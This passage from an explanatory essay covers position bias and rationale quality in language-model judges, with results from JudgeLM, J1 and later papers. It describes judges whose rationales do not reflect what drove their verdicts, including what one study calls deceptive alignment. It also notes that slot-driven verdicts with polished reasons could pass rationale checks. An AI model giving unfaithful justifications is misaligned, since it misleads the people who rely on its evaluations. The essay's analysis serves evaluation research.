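*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice on position bias: judge both orders and record a disagreement as a tie, tell the judge to ignore order, combine several judges, and require reasons before the verdict. For the imaginary judge, judging both orders would turn 50 verdicts into ties. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, object that this requires twice as many judgments and leaves the judge as unreliable as before. Both points are fair, but models ranked on the results would no longer gain an advantage from having their answers shown first.

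Averaging the verdicts over both orders keeps more information than declaring a tie when they disagree. Suppose the judge prefers the wax answer in eight of ten runs when it comes first and in four of ten when it comes second. The wax answer wins 12 of 20 runs overall, which is a fair estimate of the judge's preference with the order balanced. But the judge has written twelve arguments for the wax answer and eight for the hinge answer.

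Averaging the verdicts from the two orders corrects the result but leaves the rationales in conflict. No single run produced the averaged result, so neither rationale should be presented as its explanation. The same applies when a disagreement is scored as a tie. An honest report would include a warning that the judge's choice changed with the order, and could print both rationales under it. Even when both orders produce the same winner, the judge may praise different things in each rationale, and the agreement doesn't show which rationale is right.

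Combining judges helps less than expected because their errors overlap. A majority vote of Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges agreed with the human labels 68.2% of the time, slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone (68.8%). When Zhu and colleagues asked a small trained judge to give its reasons first, the share of pairs with the same result in both orders rose only from 73.5% to 74.4%. The bias toward the first answer shrank, but the bias toward the second grew.

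### Training on both orders

Zhu and colleagues trained the judge on verdicts written by GPT-4 and added copies of the training examples with the two answers swapped and the verdict adjusted to match. With 3,500 examples, consistency rose from 73.5% to 78.9%. However, a judge trained on 10,000 examples without swapped copies reached 78.3%, so part of the gain may have come from having more examples rather than from seeing both orders.

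In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. They rewarded one version for each correct verdict and another only when it was correct in both orders. The table gives results on a large benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training | Right per order | Right in both | Right in one only | Wrong in both |
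|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Each pair in both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, with the stricter reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Showing the judge both orders made little difference here. The stricter reward made its verdicts much more consistent, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose by 5.8 points, while the share it got right in both rose by 4.8. Its accuracy in a single order hardly changed. (The published flip rates are up to 4 points lower than those in the fourth column, perhaps because some replies contained no readable verdict. Using the published rates still gives a rise in pairs wrong in both orders.) Someone who treated a consistent verdict as a correct one would have been misled more often after this training.

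Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each answer alone. It gave the better answer the higher score in 53.8% of pairs and tied in 9.4%. They conclude that it beats the pairwise judge, which was right in both orders on at most 43.9% of pairs. But the pairwise judge had to be right in both orders to count as correct, while the scoring judge had to be right only once. If a coin toss settled the ties, the scoring judge would be right on 58.5% of pairs, which is almost exactly the pairwise judge's accuracy in a single order. Scoring answers separately removed the effect of their order but did not make the judge better at telling them apart.

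Scoring answers separately has an advantage for explanations, because each rationale concerns one answer and the two need not contradict each other. But neither rationale explains why one answer beat the other, and the scores may not match the judge's choice in a direct comparison. Feng and colleagues found such mismatches in many judges, even after averaging two scores for each answer.

A judge that has passed these checks needs testing again when the models it judges change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models to judge mathematics answers by older, weaker models. All three were less accurate on answers by newer, stronger models, counting a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. Retraining on the newer answers helped, so the drop was not only due to those answers being harder to judge.

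### Right verdicts for poor reasons

These remedies all act on the verdict, but a correct verdict can come with a poor rationale. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error. When a judge's verdict was correct, another model checked whether the rationale identified the relevant error or only restated the verdict. On 245 hard pairs, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales for correct verdicts passed this check, compared with 44.4% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

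Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared model judges' reasons with people's in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split human annotators' written reasons into separate points, typically three to seven for each pair, and asked 19 models to list their five main reasons before the verdict. Another model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that a judge's list covers. The best models scored only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two chose the preferred answer about equally often.

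One of their pairs was two advertisements with a 100-character limit. Both models picked the right answer. o3 found that the other answer broke the limit and omitted the product's name. o3-mini praised the winner's emojis and its heading, which read "Under 100 Characters", but did not check the length. o3's reasons matched three of the four human points, and o3-mini's matched none.

Wang and colleagues call it deceptive alignment when a model gives the right label for the wrong reasons. The term is stronger than the evidence supports. o3-mini may have made its choice because of emojis and a heading, in which case its rationale is a faithful account of bad judgment. Conversely, a judge that chose an answer by its slot could still give every reason that people gave. Rationale consistency measures whether a judge gives the reasons people would give, which is useful to someone revising an answer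 but doesn't measure faithfulness.

### Rewarding sound reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied two parts:

reward = match with human reasons × correct verdict

The second part is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. It is multiplied by the first part, so the judge gets no reward for good reasons when its verdict is wrong. The multiplication is necessary because, when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

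| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general questions | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. Wang and colleagues think the surge in one-sided praise suggests that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That is possible, but the judge may instead have stopped writing comparisons because they weren't rewarded. The combined reward reversed the decline, though part of its success on general questions was to be expected, because the training rewarded the same kind of match that the test measures. On creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons, the gain over the untrained judge was very small. The combined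 reward also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, the larger of the two trained judges was right on 82.0% of pairs, compared with 75.7% for the version trained on verdicts alone.

Collecting human reasons is expensive. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, replaced them with automatic scores from 0 to 1 for three qualities. Soundness (S) measures whether the answers support the rationale's claims, coverage (C) whether it addresses the important differences, and decision support (D) whether the verdict follows from what it has established. The overall score is:

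Q = (S × C × D)^(1/3)

A rationale that scores 0.9 each on soundness and decision support but 0.1 on coverage gets 0.43 overall, compared with 0.63 from an ordinary average. A judge therefore can't make up for ignoring the main issue by being right about small ones.

Sun and colleagues trained two small judges on about 8,000 pairs of judgments, each with a better and a worse example. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both judgments reached the correct verdict, so they differed only in the quality of their reasons. The training never showed a judge the same answers in both orders, but agreement between verdicts in the two orders still rose from 61.2% to 74.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.9% to 81.4% for Qwen3 8B.

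Those gains are relative to the untrained models, so they include the benefit of learning from correct verdicts. In a narrower comparison with training on verdicts alone, adding the pairs that differ only in their reasons raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. Sound reasons probably help a judge resist being swayed by order, but they account for only part of the improvement, and the added pairs also gave the judge more training data.

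Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important point changed. Llama's rationales took account of the change 88.9% of the time after training, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true 11.1% of the time, down from 34.0%. This is good evidence that the trained judge reads the answers more closely when it writes its reasons. But the test examined only the rationales, so it doesn't show whether the verdict depended on the edited point. Sun and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the rationales reflect how the judge decides.

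Such training may also weaken some of the checks. A judge that has learned to write specific, accurate rationales will probably write them for its remaining slot-driven verdicts too, and those rationales would pass both the second reader and the claim check. The swap and the controlled edits would still work, because they test only which answer the judge chooses.
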